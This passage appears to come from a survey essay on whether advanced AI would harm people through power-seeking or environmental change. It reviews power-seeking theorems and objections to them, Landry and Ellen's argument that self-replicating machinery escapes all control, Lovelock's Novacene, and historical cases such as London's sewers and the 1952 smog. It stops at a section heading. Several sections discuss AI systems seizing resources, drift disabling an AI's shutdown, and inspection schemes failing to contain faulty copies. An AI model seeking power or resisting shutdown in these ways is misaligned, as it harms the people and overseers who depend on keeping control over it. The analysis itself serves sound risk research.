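The Bit Universe is a toy example in which each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a digit. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it values. Suppose a region it values reads 000 and the human region, to which it is indifferent, reads 101. The agent burns all three digits in the human region and uses the energy to turn 000 into 111.

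Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this to the Earth using energy figures. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds around 100 million joules. By these figures, burning all the living matter on a plot of land would yield about as much energy as the plot receives from ten days of sunlight. A system seeking energy would therefore gain far more by covering the land with solar panels than by burning the forest on it, though either would destroy the forest.

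In these models, the larger supply of energy in space is not enough to make powerful machines leave people alone, because an agent can use both that energy and the Earth's. Anyone arguing that the agent would spare the Earth has to show that it would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. Trade offers people limited protection for the same reason, since the agent trades with them only while trade brings in more than force would.

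The theorems allow for delay. They concern plans that use idle resources, so a system with better uses for everything it owned might ignore the Earth until those uses ran out. Extraction may also take substantial resources, especially if people can defend themselves.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model makes strong assumptions. The agent in effect knows everything relevant and always finds the best plan. It stands outside the world it acts on, and the model treats other powerful agents only as part of a predictable environment. Regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, whereas real regions share an atmosphere. Like Korinek's model, this one can represent machines cutting down a forest for its land, but not fumes from a factory killing a forest on another continent.

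### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems give no reason to expect an agent to be indifferent to people. He accepts that an indifferent agent would treat people badly, and compares this to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. But human designers would choose how much weight the agent gave to the region where people live. If that weight were high, the same mathematics would imply that the agent would move resources into the region.

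Benson-Tilsen and Soares had partly anticipated this. In the Bit Universe, an agent that values the human region highly fills it with ones, regardless of what its inhabitants would have preferred. They argue that human preferences are too complicated for a powerful system to satisfy by accident. Thorstad replies that this claim may be important but that the theorems do not support it. He also finds it odd to imagine an agent that is clever enough to overpower humanity but can value nothing subtler than a count of ones.

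He suggests some fairly simple safeguards. Developers could have a system estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic, and reject any action that scored too low. They could also cap the utility the system can gain from any outcome, so that enormous benefits elsewhere would not outweigh the loss of the Earth. These safeguards would work only if developers could reliably build them into a system and keep them there, an engineering problem that neither side's mathematics addresses.

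*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) focuses on how much power AI systems would seek. Thorstad argues that to show these systems would endanger humanity, one must show that they would pursue power to the point of accepting humanity's permanent disempowerment. Showing that power would be useful to them, or even that they would seek some of it, is not enough. Similarly, money helps with most of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

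Thorstad discusses AI systems that learned the wrong goal. One system, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to cut them as fast as possible and caused deforestation when researchers moved it to a new environment. Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence than its behaviour when it has a task to finish and the means to cause harm.

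The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea without relying on regions or resource rules. He considers an agent whose goals are unknown and treats every outcome as equally likely to be its favourite. If one choice leaves open every outcome that another does, and more, the agent is more likely than not to pick it. If a choice widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to pick it and will even accept some risk to do so.

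Real choices rarely look like this, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. A machine that seized farmland, for example, might gain more energy but lose human trading partners. Tarsney proves that in many situations no measure of power can rank an agent's options without information about its goals. He expects the theory to predict behaviour better when an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. He leaves open whether it will be hard to train power-seeking tendencies out of AI systems.

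None of these objections touches the danger in Korinek's model, where machines can outbid people for land without seeking power at all.

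## Arguments that machines must destroy, or must protect, the living world

The models of competition for land and energy leave out the air and the climate. Two other arguments start from machines' physical needs and reach opposite conclusions. The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI risk, argue that a self-sufficient machine economy must eventually kill all life on Earth, whatever its builders intended. James Lovelock, the British scientist best known for the Gaia hypothesis, argued in his book *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines would protect life because they would need it to keep the planet cool.

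### Nine steps to the end of life

Landry and Ellen call their theory substrate needs convergence. A substrate is the material that makes up a system, such as silicon and metal in a computer. Will Petillo, who did not take a position on whether the theory is true, summarised it in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024):

1. No system can fully sense, predict or control the world around it.
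2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Those effects include new parts that favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Natural selection favours these parts over parts that keep to the original goals.
5. Holding them back takes more control than any system can have.
6. The parts that best serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the rest.
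7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machines therefore keep expanding, and all biological life dies as a side effect.

The theory treats even a single superintelligent AI as a population of parts. These parts vary because cosmic rays corrupt data and because the system learns new code, assembles hardware slightly differently or connects old parts in new ways. A part can multiply without any wish to do so if its effects on its surroundings happen to produce more parts like it.

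Petillo compares this with cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that start to grow out of control, but some escape and kill the body. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen gives the example of toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host. A rat is far more capable than a single-celled parasite, but that does not help it notice the infection.

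Petillo writes that human industry damages nature too, but people depend on nature, and the local collapses they have lived through push them towards restraint. AI, he writes, has no such "baked-in incentive" to protect living things. But people have already crossed planetary boundaries, which shows how weak their incentive can be.

The argument depends mainly on two of its nine steps, and either could be true without the other. Step seven is that machines and living things need incompatible conditions. Step five is that no system can stop its own parts from drifting towards growth. If only step seven were true, machines could keep their heat and poisons in sealed buildings or uninhabited places. If only step five were true, machines would multiply in a climate where people could still live, and the danger would be competition for land and energy, as in Korinek's model.

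### Whether machines need a different planet

Ellen's evidence for incompatible conditions comes mainly from manufacturing. Making a silicon ingot takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, while finished chips run best when very cold because their wires have less resistance. A human body needs to be close to room temperature throughout its life. Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, adds that carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500 °C and silica compounds between 500 and 3,000 °C. It also points out that people need oxygen and water, while machines would do better without them because they cause rust.

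But 1,400 °C is the temperature inside a furnace, and people already work in the factories around such furnaces. A factory owner has good reason to keep the heat in, because escaping heat wastes fuel. Removing oxygen from the air would help protect machines from rust, but painting steel or filling a room with nitrogen is surely cheaper than changing a planet's atmosphere.

Ellen also argues that standardised hardware would withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than a body can. Machines built with it would not need the present climate, but this tolerance would give them no reason to change it.

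Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are misleading examples because they are easy to measure and control. Machines would also need countless subtler conditions, and selection would favour parts that produced these conditions without any control system detecting it. Ellen does not say what the conditions are, so nobody can check whether they would harm living things.

The theory's defenders accept that it would apply little, if at all, to workers that a company bred from living tissue. But according to Yen's summary, computers built from carbon would still take up resources, though they would probably poison their surroundings less. People have outcompeted chimpanzees even though the two species share most of their biology.

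### Whether a system can restrain its own parts

Petillo writes that proving step five is beyond the scope of his summary. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen did not supply one. He replied that the reasoning was unfamiliar, that readers tended to dismiss it after a quick look, and that they would have to understand it in outline before a formal version could help them. The claim that no possible system can do something is very strong, and it needs a proof that other people can check, even though new mathematics can be hard to follow.

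Ellen compares control with selection instead of offering a proof. A control system can correct only the effects it can detect, model and evaluate in time, whereas selection acts on every physical effect that helps a part to persist, including effects nobody is tracking. Petillo adds that small errors cancel out in some systems and grow in others. For example, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, but a tiny error in the position of one of three orbiting bodies eventually ruins a forecast of their paths.

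Selection has the wider reach, but that alone does not establish step five. A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C without tracking every draught. Similarly, a system might not need to foresee every change in its parts if it could control which parts were copied.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a faulty part copies itself twice a year on average. If inspections remove such parts after an average of three months, each leaves an average of half a copy, and the faulty line dies out. If removal takes an average of a year, each leaves two copies and the fault spreads. New faults keep appearing in both cases, but they build up only in the second.

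Ellen would reply that inspection favours the faults it misses, because error correction removes the detectable variants and leaves the rest to multiply. This is a serious point, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. Inspection therefore has to keep improving, and whether it can improve fast enough is an empirical question about rates.

Several readers doubted that small errors must add up to a disaster. One pointed out that people, despite their limitations, use backups and wide safety margins to run some complicated systems with very low failure rates, and argued that a more intelligent system should find this easier. Petillo replied that a superintelligence would be managing the whole world rather than one machine, and would lack the dependence on nature that makes people notice when they are going wrong.

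Another defender of the theory mentioned the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. Many small lapses had combined in a way nobody had planned for. The example shows that careful engineering can fail, but the theory depends on failures that reproduce, and one aircraft losing a door does not cause others to lose theirs.

A reader of Ellen's post proposed a more specific defence, in which a large population of identical AI systems could check one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed. They could detect changes with checksums, short codes calculated from a file that no longer match if the file is altered. Ellen answered that such methods catch a corrupted bit but cannot show whether a neural network has learned something harmful, or how thousands of machines will affect one another. He is right that a checksum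 cannot distinguish a good change from a bad one. A cautious designer might therefore freeze the software that controls copying and let only the rest learn, although the hardware running it would still wear out and need replacing.

Linda Linsefors, who has discussed the theory with Ellen at length, thinks the main question is whether error rates can fall far enough, including errors from interacting with the environment as well as hardware faults. She believes even a single AI would probably be complex enough to have semi-independent parts, so having only one would not remove the risk.

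Another suggestion was that an AI that cared about people would foresee that it would drift and shut itself down first. Ellen responded that the drift might disable the shutdown before the AI discovered the problem. Petillo added that if the AI had already spread across the world, switching it off would favour whichever parts were hardest to switch off. An AI still confined to a laboratory could shut itself down much more easily.

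### A barrier that must never fail

In Yen's summary of Landry's version, a barrier would separate the machines' environment from ours, and only the machines would be strong enough to maintain it. The barrier would have to be perfect forever, because nothing on our side eats silicon and a single machine lineage that got through could multiply.

Yen's summary argues that machines would have no reason to maintain the barrier. It divides everything people trade into physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and concludes that people could offer machines nothing in any of the three. One reader objected that this only restates the usual alignment problem, in which an AI does not care about people unless its designers make it care. Landry replied that alignment itself depends on a shared metabolism, so beings that live on different energy and materials must develop different aims. The reply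 does not demonstrate that shared values depend on shared biology.

The timescale also matters because control must be perfect. If the chance of a fatal breach were one in a thousand each year, the chance over 500 years would be about 39%. At one in a million each year, it would be only 0.05%, though a breach would become almost certain over hundreds of millions of years. If the yearly chance began at one in a thousand and halved every century, the total over all future time would be about 18%. Imperfect control therefore leads to certain failure only if the risk does not fall fast enough. Petillo expects the risk to rise as the machinery gains more parts that interact in more ways.

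Petillo's summary gives no timescale, but he rejected a reader's suggestion that the argument depends on infinite time. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that self-sufficient machinery would destroy the Earth's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen says machines would evolve far faster than living things did because they would start with ready-made code and factories, copy code exactly and replace hardware in days to months. He gives no calculation that gets from these reasons to the 500-year figure.

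The claim that machines would destroy all biological life is also much stronger than the claim that they would destroy humanity. Lovelock himself mentions specialised microbes that live at up to about 120 °C, so machines could make the Earth deadly to people long before they made it deadly to all life.

### Lovelock's peace between machines and life

Lovelock expected machines to design and build their own successors, which would soon think thousands of times faster than people. He called these successors cyborgs, though they would contain no flesh. Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from *Novacene*, predicts that cyborgs will need people "and the whole organic world" to regulate the climate, so there will be no war between cyborgs and people.

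The prediction rests on the Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. According to the hypothesis, living things, rocks, air and oceans form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. By Lovelock's figures, the Sun has become 20% brighter over the past 3.5 billion years, enough to heat the Earth's surface to 50 °C. He thought life had prevented this warming, mainly by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

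He and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson illustrated the idea in 1983 with Daisyworld, a computer model of a planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies warm the planet by absorbing sunlight, while white ones cool it by reflecting sunlight. As the planet's star brightens, white daisies spread and the temperature stays fairly steady, although no daisy is trying to control it.

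Lovelock's conclusion that cyborgs would protect people depends on machines needing a cool Earth, needing living things to keep it cool, and needing people to be among those living things.

### How cool machines need the Earth to be

In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock sets the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet, including silicon-based intelligence, at an average temperature of 47 °C. Above that, he argues, the Earth would fairly quickly and irreversibly become like Venus. Water vapour traps heat, the heat evaporates more of the sea, and the added vapour traps more heat.

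During the Second World War, he and a colleague burned their own skin to find out how much heat it could stand, and found that a copper rod at 50 °C caused a first-degree burn in a minute. This part of his evidence doesn't apply to chips, whose heat limits engineers measure separately. His argument about machines rests on the danger of a runaway greenhouse effect, which would destroy them along with everything else.

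The Earth's average temperature is now about 15 °C, far below Lovelock's limit. Machines that cared only about keeping the Earth from becoming like Venus might accept an extra 10 °C, which would be disastrous for many people. Lovelock's best reply is that they would want a safety margin. He feared that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could disable the planet's natural cooling, and that a warm Earth would be less likely to recover. Cautious machines might therefore want a climate close to the present one, but they would still not need oxygen.

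### Whether the Earth would stay cool without life

Some of the Earth's cooling is purely chemical. Rain carries carbon dioxide out of the air and reacts with silicate rocks, and the carbon eventually settles on the sea floor as limestone. Volcanoes return carbon dioxide to the air. The reaction with the rocks speeds up when it is warmer, so it acts as a slow thermostat. Plants make the rocks break down faster, and sea creatures build shells from the products, but limestone would still form without them.

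*Climate Cycling on Early Mars Caused by the Carbonate-Silicate Cycle* (2016) calculates that the Earth would gradually warm by about 7 °C if land plants disappeared. This would bring the average temperature to about 22 °C, which is dangerous for people but far below Lovelock's limit. *Constraining the climate and ocean pH of the early Earth* (2018) finds that the early Earth would have stayed below 50 °C even if life has since made rocks on land break down up to a thousand times faster. Reactions between seawater and the sea floor provide the extra cooling. In the model, temperatures could approach 100 °C if these reactions did not respond to the climate.

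*A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) describes a simulated lifeless Earth that reaches many of today's conditions after a cooler history than the real one, whereas Lovelock would have expected a hotter one. The researchers tuned the model to match the present Earth, which life has helped to shape, so it can show only that a lifeless planet could have ended up like ours.

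Other models support Lovelock. *The effect of a biosphere on the habitable timespan of stagnant-lid planets* (2024) simulates planets without moving crustal plates. Life keeps the surface at about 35 °C or below for almost the whole habitable period, whereas a lifeless surface warms to about 80 °C before a runaway greenhouse begins. These temperatures do not apply directly to the Earth, because its moving plates recycle carbon differently. Timothy Lenton and Werner von Bloh found that life could keep the Earth habitable when it would otherwise be too hot for living things. They expected today's biosphere to remain resilient for at least 800 million years.

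Together, the models suggest that life cools the Earth modestly now and might become essential as the Sun brightens, but that need is very far off. Lovelock put dangerous solar heating several hundred million years away, and *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) finds that complex life on land may last nearly twice as long as scientists had thought. Lovelock told the science writer Corey Powell that such a future would seem an eternity to beings that think 10,000 times faster than people, and that they "may not worry" about it (Powell, 2019, *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*). Without that worry, they would lose their main reason to keep the living world.

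Machines could also cool the planet by means other than preserving life. In *James Lovelock*, an interview with Science Focus, Lovelock suggests that cyborgs could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* describes such projects as an addition to preserving life, but machines that could build enough mirrors would not need the forests for cooling. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, the journalist Bryan Appleyard, who edited Lovelock's book, presents preserving life as the best way to keep cool. It might well take the least work, since forests and plankton maintain themselves, but machines would have to weigh that benefit against the solar energy they could collect from the forested land.

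Scientists also disagree about Gaia itself. According to the London Review of Books' *our cyborg progeny*, Watson later moved away from Lovelock's view that living planets naturally regulate their climates. He suggested that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable for long enough. If so, Earth's long record of mild temperatures is weak evidence that life will keep it mild.

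### Whether needing life means needing people

When Science Focus asked Lovelock why cyborgs would need people, he said that plants have to capture the Sun's energy, while people contribute more through their intelligence. This is a weak reason, because he also expected cyborgs to be far more intelligent than people. Meehan Crist, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, could not see why people were necessary for controlling the climate and wondered if cyborgs would keep people around out of nostalgia.

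People burn the fuels that are now warming the planet, so machines whose goal was to keep the Earth cool and its forests healthy could have a reason to restrict human activity. Lovelock imagined cyborgs exhibiting live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. Such a collection would not need eight billion people to preserve the species.

Lovelock also qualified his promise of peace with the words "initially at least". Later in the book, machines replace plants with electronic light collectors. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) describes the resulting world as having brown skies and too little oxygen, and quotes Lovelock's expectation that "organic Gaia will probably die".

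In the long run, Lovelock and Landry predict much the same outcome. Landry expects unstoppable drift to cause it, while Lovelock expects the machines to cooperate for a period and then remake the planet to suit themselves. It is unclear from Lovelock's accounts how long that period would last. Appleyard reports that he expected the age of cyborgs to last about a century, while Powell reports about a billion years.

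### What would have to be measured

Landry's argument needs a figure for how much machines would gain by making the Earth unfit for people. The difference in cost between running industry in today's atmosphere and in one that suits machines better matters more than how well chips tolerate heat or corrosive air, which tests can show. A modest law or a mild preference for keeping people alive might be enough to protect the air if sealing furnaces and cleaning exhaust cost little, but if they cost a great deal, competition would push every machine company towards dumping its waste.

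Researchers could begin testing step five without building a self-sufficient machine economy. They could let software copy and modify itself inside a closed network, have other software remove faulty copies, and count how many successors each fault left. Landry's case would be much stronger if that number rose above one as the population grew, however much inspection improved. If it stayed below one at every size, the claim that control must fail would be much weaker, though a small network could not rule out failure in a global economy.

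To test Lovelock's argument, climate scientists would have to estimate how much the Earth would warm without life over the period machines plan for. Engineers would have to compare the cost of mirrors to offset that warming with the value of the land and sunlight that living things use. People would also need to know how quickly oxygen would fall if machines replaced the plants, because a planet without oxygen could still be cool enough for machines.

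## Historical cases in which shared exposure moved the powerful to act

Petillo's contrast between AI and people assumes that people who depend on clean air and water have a reason to protect both. The less often this reason led powerful people to act in the past, the less protection the public would lose if power passed to machines.

### When rank began to buy longer life

British aristocrats left good records of births and deaths, so demographers can compare them with everyone else. *Estimates of Life Expectancy in Various High Mortality Populations* reproduces the demographer Thomas Hollingsworth's estimates that children born into the peerage between 1550 and 1574 could expect to live about 38 years, and those born a century later only around 30. The economist Angus Deaton, quoted in the blog post *Historical Heresy*, notes that dukes' families lived no longer than the general English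 population until 1750. By 1850–1874 they lived about 20 years longer.

Deaton reasoned that dukes would always have paid for longer lives but had nothing effective to buy before 1750, when treatments such as smallpox inoculation began to help those who could afford them. Kendall, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Health inequality in Britain before 1750*, dispute this. They separated deaths by age and found that dukes' children were often more likely than others to die before age 5, but less likely to die between 5 and 14. They attribute the early deaths partly to wet-nursing, because mothers who did not breastfeed became pregnant again sooner, and babies born close together were weaker. Early deaths fell sharply around 1750, when breastfeeding became fashionable among the wealthy.

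Equal lifespans do not prove that rich and poor faced the same dangers. In its worst years, plague roughly doubled deaths among European nobles, but it raised total deaths in seventeenth-century London to five or six times the normal level. Nobles could afford to leave town. The figures for nobles come from family trees, which tend to omit families that died out, so their true toll was probably higher. War was a particular danger to noblemen, about 30% of whom died in battle before 1550 and fewer than 5% afterwards.

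Simple self-interest does not explain the timing of sanitation reform. Aristocrats did little about sanitation while they were dying as young as everyone else, and British towns built most of their sewers when aristocrats were already living much longer than other people. But aristocrats could spend much of the year on country estates, while manufacturers, shopkeepers and lawyers had to live near their work, and often near the slums.

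### Neighbours who could infect one another

In *Zorg en de staat* (1989), published in English as *In Care of the State*, the Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan argues that epidemics taught wealthy townspeople how much they depended on the poor. One family's filth could endanger a whole city. Nobody knew when cholera would strike or whether any private precaution would work, so the remedy had to be compulsory and cover everyone.

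At first the disease set people against each other. Some slum-dwellers believed that the elite was poisoning them, while the rich blamed it on the dirty habits of the poor. Prosperous townspeople feared riots and crime as well as infection, and de Swaan treats all three fears as reasons they accepted inspectors, police and higher taxes. Epidemics also threatened to halt trade, so even merchants who felt safe at home had reason to worry.

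Doctors disagreed about how disease spread. Some thought it passed from person to person and recommended quarantine, which businessmen opposed because it blocked trade. Others blamed miasma, a harmful vapour that supposedly rose from rotting waste, and recommended drains, clean streets and running water. The miasma theory was wrong, but de Swaan thinks it led to much more effective reforms. Rich people who believed it had reason to worry about any cesspool upwind of their homes.

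Companies and councils usually laid pipes first in new, prosperous districts, where residents paid for their own comfort, so fear of infection did not determine when the pipes arrived. The flushing toilet, which needed both running water and a sewer, was a strong selling point. Landlords in older districts resisted the expense, and in England they formed what became known as the "dirty party". Poor districts usually got pipes last, after the pumping stations and main pipes were in place. By then, officials had only to compare the small cost of extending the network with the continuing risk of infection.

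De Swaan concludes that the fear of epidemics shaped the debate but did not determine when construction took place. On his account, shared exposure explains the last connections better than the first. It also helps to explain which services became public. A household without a telephone does not endanger its neighbours' health, and telephones, like gas and electricity, stayed in private hands in some countries. Police, water, sewers and refuse collection became public almost everywhere.

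### Four cholera epidemics and the money that came later

The British record supports his point about timing. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) gives the death toll for each of England's four great cholera epidemics, although de Swaan puts the 1832 toll at only 18,000.

| Epidemic | Deaths | Public action during or soon after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–1832 | 32,000 | Emergency cleaning and temporary health boards |
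| 1848–1849 | 62,000 | Public Health Act of 1848 and a national board of health |
| 1853–1854 | 20,000 | A single board of works for London in 1855 |
| 1866–1867 | 14,000 | Sanitary Act of 1866, then public health acts in 1872 and 1875 |

The emergency measures from the first epidemic lapsed as soon as the danger seemed to have passed. The reformer Edwin Chadwick published a report on the filth of British towns in 1842, but Parliament did not pass the Public Health Act until 1848, when cholera was again moving across Europe. The act let towns set up health boards and let a national board impose one where the yearly death rate exceeded 23 per 1,000. According to the introduction to *Extracts from Appendix A (Report of Dr. Sutherland)*, the national board had two full-time medical inspectors. The board's opponents forced Chadwick out in 1854, and Parliament abolished the board in 1858.

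Most of the money came after the last of the four epidemics. Lizzeri and Persico report that local authorities applied for £11 million in subsidised sanitary loans between 1848 and 1870, and £84 million between 1871 and 1897. The yearly average rose from about half a million pounds to about three million. The 1875 act required local authorities to build the sewers their districts needed.

Cholera therefore explains the timing of the early laws much better than it explains the spending. It could frighten Parliament into acting within months, but sewers took decades to build and pay for, and the fear did not last that long. Typhoid and other everyday infections killed people between epidemics and may have given towns a steadier reason to build. By the 1860s, scientists also accepted that dirty drinking water spread disease, so councils had better reason to believe the money would save lives.

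### Votes for sewers

Many British towns could not have built sewers in 1830 even if their leading citizens had wanted them. Small, often self-appointed groups ran the town corporations and spent much of the income on feasts, salaries and cheap leases for their own members. Lizzeri and Persico argue that wealthy voters extended the vote partly to end this waste and get public works.

The argument depends on how candidates win votes. Suppose that a town has £1,000 to spend and 100 voters, of whom only 30 might change sides. A candidate can offer each of those 30 about £33, and the other 70 nothing, and defeat a rival who promises a sewer worth £5 to every resident. If 1,000 people can vote and 300 of them might change sides, the same money gives each of the 300 only about £3, and the candidate who promises the sewer wins. The 70 neglected voters therefore gain by sharing the vote, even if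 they care nothing for the people who receive it.

Public spending changed roughly as the theory predicts. Local government's share of all public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Meanwhile, spending on the poor fell from a peak of 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. Elections to town councils, which built sewers, also became more democratic after 1835, while the bodies that paid poor relief gave wealthy property owners up to six votes each. If compassion had motivated the elite, they would probably not have let poor relief fall while spending on public works rose.

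Wealthy voters had a reason to value sewers in poor districts because infection could spread from there to their own. In 1838 the statistician William Farr warned that epidemics from London's East End "travel to the west and prove fatal". Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, more than ten years below the national figure. Lizzeri and Persico show that life expectancy in most professions rose together from the 1870s, which they take as a sign that all classes had suffered from the same filth. Better food and higher wages could also explain this pattern.

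Other economists think British elites gave up some power because they feared a revolution. Lizzeri and Persico accept that this fear may have contributed, but point out that a frightened elite should have spent more on the poor, not less.

In *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England* (2024), Chapman tested the link between the right to vote and public works in 150 towns from 1867 to 1900. He compared spending as the share of men with the vote changed, allowing for lasting differences between towns, national trends, population growth and crowding. Spending was highest when about half of adult men could vote. Where more men could vote, spending was lower, by up to a quarter of the typical town's total. Spending also grew more slowly in towns where the reforms of 1869–1878 gave the vote to more poor men.

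This fits the idea that middle-class voters wanted sewers, but Chapman rejects the claim that demand for public spending explains why elites extended the vote so far. Poor families lived closest to the filth, yet he finds that poor voters preferred lower taxes, probably because they needed the money for food. The middle class was close enough to the danger to worry and rich enough to pay for sewers. Shared exposure seems to have had the most influence on people in that position, and less on those too poor to pay or rich enough to move away.

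### The Great Stink

Parliament was exposed to London's sewage in the summer of 1858. The city had been closing cesspools and sending their contents through the sewers into the Thames, which flows past the Houses of Parliament. In June, hot weather and low water made the smell unbearable. Staff covered the windows with blinds soaked in chloride of lime, a disinfectant, and members discussed moving elsewhere.

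By 1856, Joseph Bazalgette, chief engineer of London's new board of works, had drawn up a plan for large sewers running parallel to the Thames. They would catch the waste before it reached the river and carry it east of the city, but the board and the government could not agree on where the sewers should end or who should pay.

Benjamin Disraeli, the finance minister, introduced a bill on 15 July 1858, and it became law 18 days later. The act allowed the board to borrow £3 million with a government guarantee and to build without government approval of its plans. London's property owners and tenants would repay the loan over 40 years through a special local tax. Bazalgette's workers built 82 miles of main sewers, at a final cost of more than £4 million. The Prince of Wales opened the southern pumping station in 1865, and the system was largely complete by 1875.

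London's Great Stink of 1858 is the clearest case of shared exposure speeding up a decision. Cholera had killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–1849 without ending the deadlock over sewers, and there was no cholera epidemic in 1858. But the smell was worst along the river, where the legislators worked, and many of them believed it could kill. It was also easier for them to act because most of the cost would fall on London rather than on the landowners and counties that many of them represented.

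But without the engineers, there would have been no scheme to approve. The quick decision also didn't protect everyone equally. When cholera returned in 1866, it killed more than 5,000 people in East London, where the new sewers were not yet finished and a water company had supplied contaminated water. The system also released untreated sewage into the river further downstream, away from Parliament.

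### Water mains in segregated American cities

American cities in the late nineteenth century offer a harder test, because many white officials did not want to help Black residents. Cities gave Black children much worse schools and gave Black districts little police protection. In *The Limits of Jim Crow* (2002), the economic historian Werner Troesken asked why these cities nevertheless gave many Black households water and sewers.

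In *Water, Race, and Disease* (2004), Troesken argued that white residents' desire to protect themselves from disease could lead even racist officials to improve water services for Black residents. Typhoid spread through water that contained human waste, so people in a white district with good pipes could still catch it from a Black district without them. Bad schools in Black districts posed no such health risk to white residents.

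In Memphis, where Black and white families often lived close together, an estimated 86% of white households and 72% of Black households had sewers in the years after the city built them. Outside Chelsea, an outlying and mostly Black district, the figure was 93% for both groups. In Savannah, which was more segregated, 88% of white households had sewers but only 59% of Black households did.

Engineering could explain much of the same pattern. Once a water main runs under a street, connecting another house costs little, whoever lives there. A city can save much more by not laying a main to a separate district, and Memphis left out one such district, Chelsea. Property owners also had a financial reason to want pipes. In Chicago, property values more than doubled after a district received water and sewers.

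Beach, Parman and Saavedra (2022), in *Segregation and the Initial Provision of Water in the United States*, tested whether segregation affected when 72 cities began their waterworks. They measured segregation by how often Black households had white neighbours in the 1880 census, which workers collected door to door. The typical city in the more segregated half began its waterworks in 1854, compared with 1869 in the less segregated half. After allowing for region, population and the size of the Black community, the gap was still about 13 years.

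The more segregated cities nevertheless took longer to control typhoid. Their death rates were about twice as high in any given year and did not fall to the other cities' 1897 level until 1912. In 1940, 81% of their households had flush toilets, compared with 90% in the less segregated cities.

To explain this, Beach and colleagues model an official who values white residents more than Black ones. He lays the first mains in the whitest district and stops when he thinks the next mile is not worth its cost. Segregation lets him serve most white residents without paying for Black districts, so he starts sooner and stops sooner. He ignores the risk that infections will spread back from districts without pipes. Real cities that behaved like him were ignoring, or at least underestimating, a danger to their own white residents.

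An earlier study also raises doubts about how large that danger was. In *Race, Disease, and the Provision of Water in American Cities, 1889–1921*, Troesken (2001) compared public and private water companies using typhoid rates, investment patterns and records from 14 towns in North Carolina. Public ownership cut disease sharply among Black residents but only slightly among white residents. If Black districts had been a major source of infection for white ones, white disease rates should have fallen more. Officials may still have feared infection, because they had to decide before anyone could measure the benefit.

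Shared exposure probably helped Black households in mixed streets, where cheap connections also helped. It did much less for those in separate districts. Even a real risk of infection was often not enough to make officials spend money on people they did not value, once the two groups lived in clearly separate areas.

### The smog of 1952

From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London. The smoke seeped indoors, and a theatre had to abandon an opera because the audience could not see the stage. The government counted about 4,000 more deaths than usual. Later researchers included the extra deaths of the following months and put the toll at about 12,000. Most of the dead were elderly, very young or already ill.

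Ministers and members of Parliament breathed this air too, but the government responded slowly. Harold Macmillan, then housing minister, advised his colleagues in 1953 that they could not do very much but could seem to be very busy. Household fires caused much of the smoke, but Britain was short of smokeless fuel and voters liked their open fires.

The government appointed a committee under the engineer Hugh Beaver in July 1953. In its final report in November 1954, the committee estimated that air pollution cost the country £250 million a year. Gerald Nabarro, a backbencher in the governing party, then introduced a bill but withdrew it when the government promised to legislate. The Clean Air Act became law in July 1956, three and a half years after the smog. It restricted dark smoke from chimneys and let councils create smoke control areas, where householders could recover at least 70% of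 the cost of adapting their fireplaces.

Londoners of all classes had breathed smoky air for generations before Parliament passed the Clean Air Act of 1956. Deadly fogs covered the city in 1873, 1880 and 1891, and a smoke law of 1926 exempted private houses. By the 1950s, every adult had a vote, newspapers were reporting the deaths, and gas, electricity and smokeless fuel were becoming practical replacements for coal. Those changes explain more of the 1956 act than ministers' fear for their own lungs, which had little visible effect on what they did in the year after the 1952 smog. The law's supporters could also point to smoke that everyone had seen. The act did much less about sulphur dioxide, an invisible gas that also came from burning coal.

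## Historical cases in which the powerful escaped the harm

### Upwind of the chimneys

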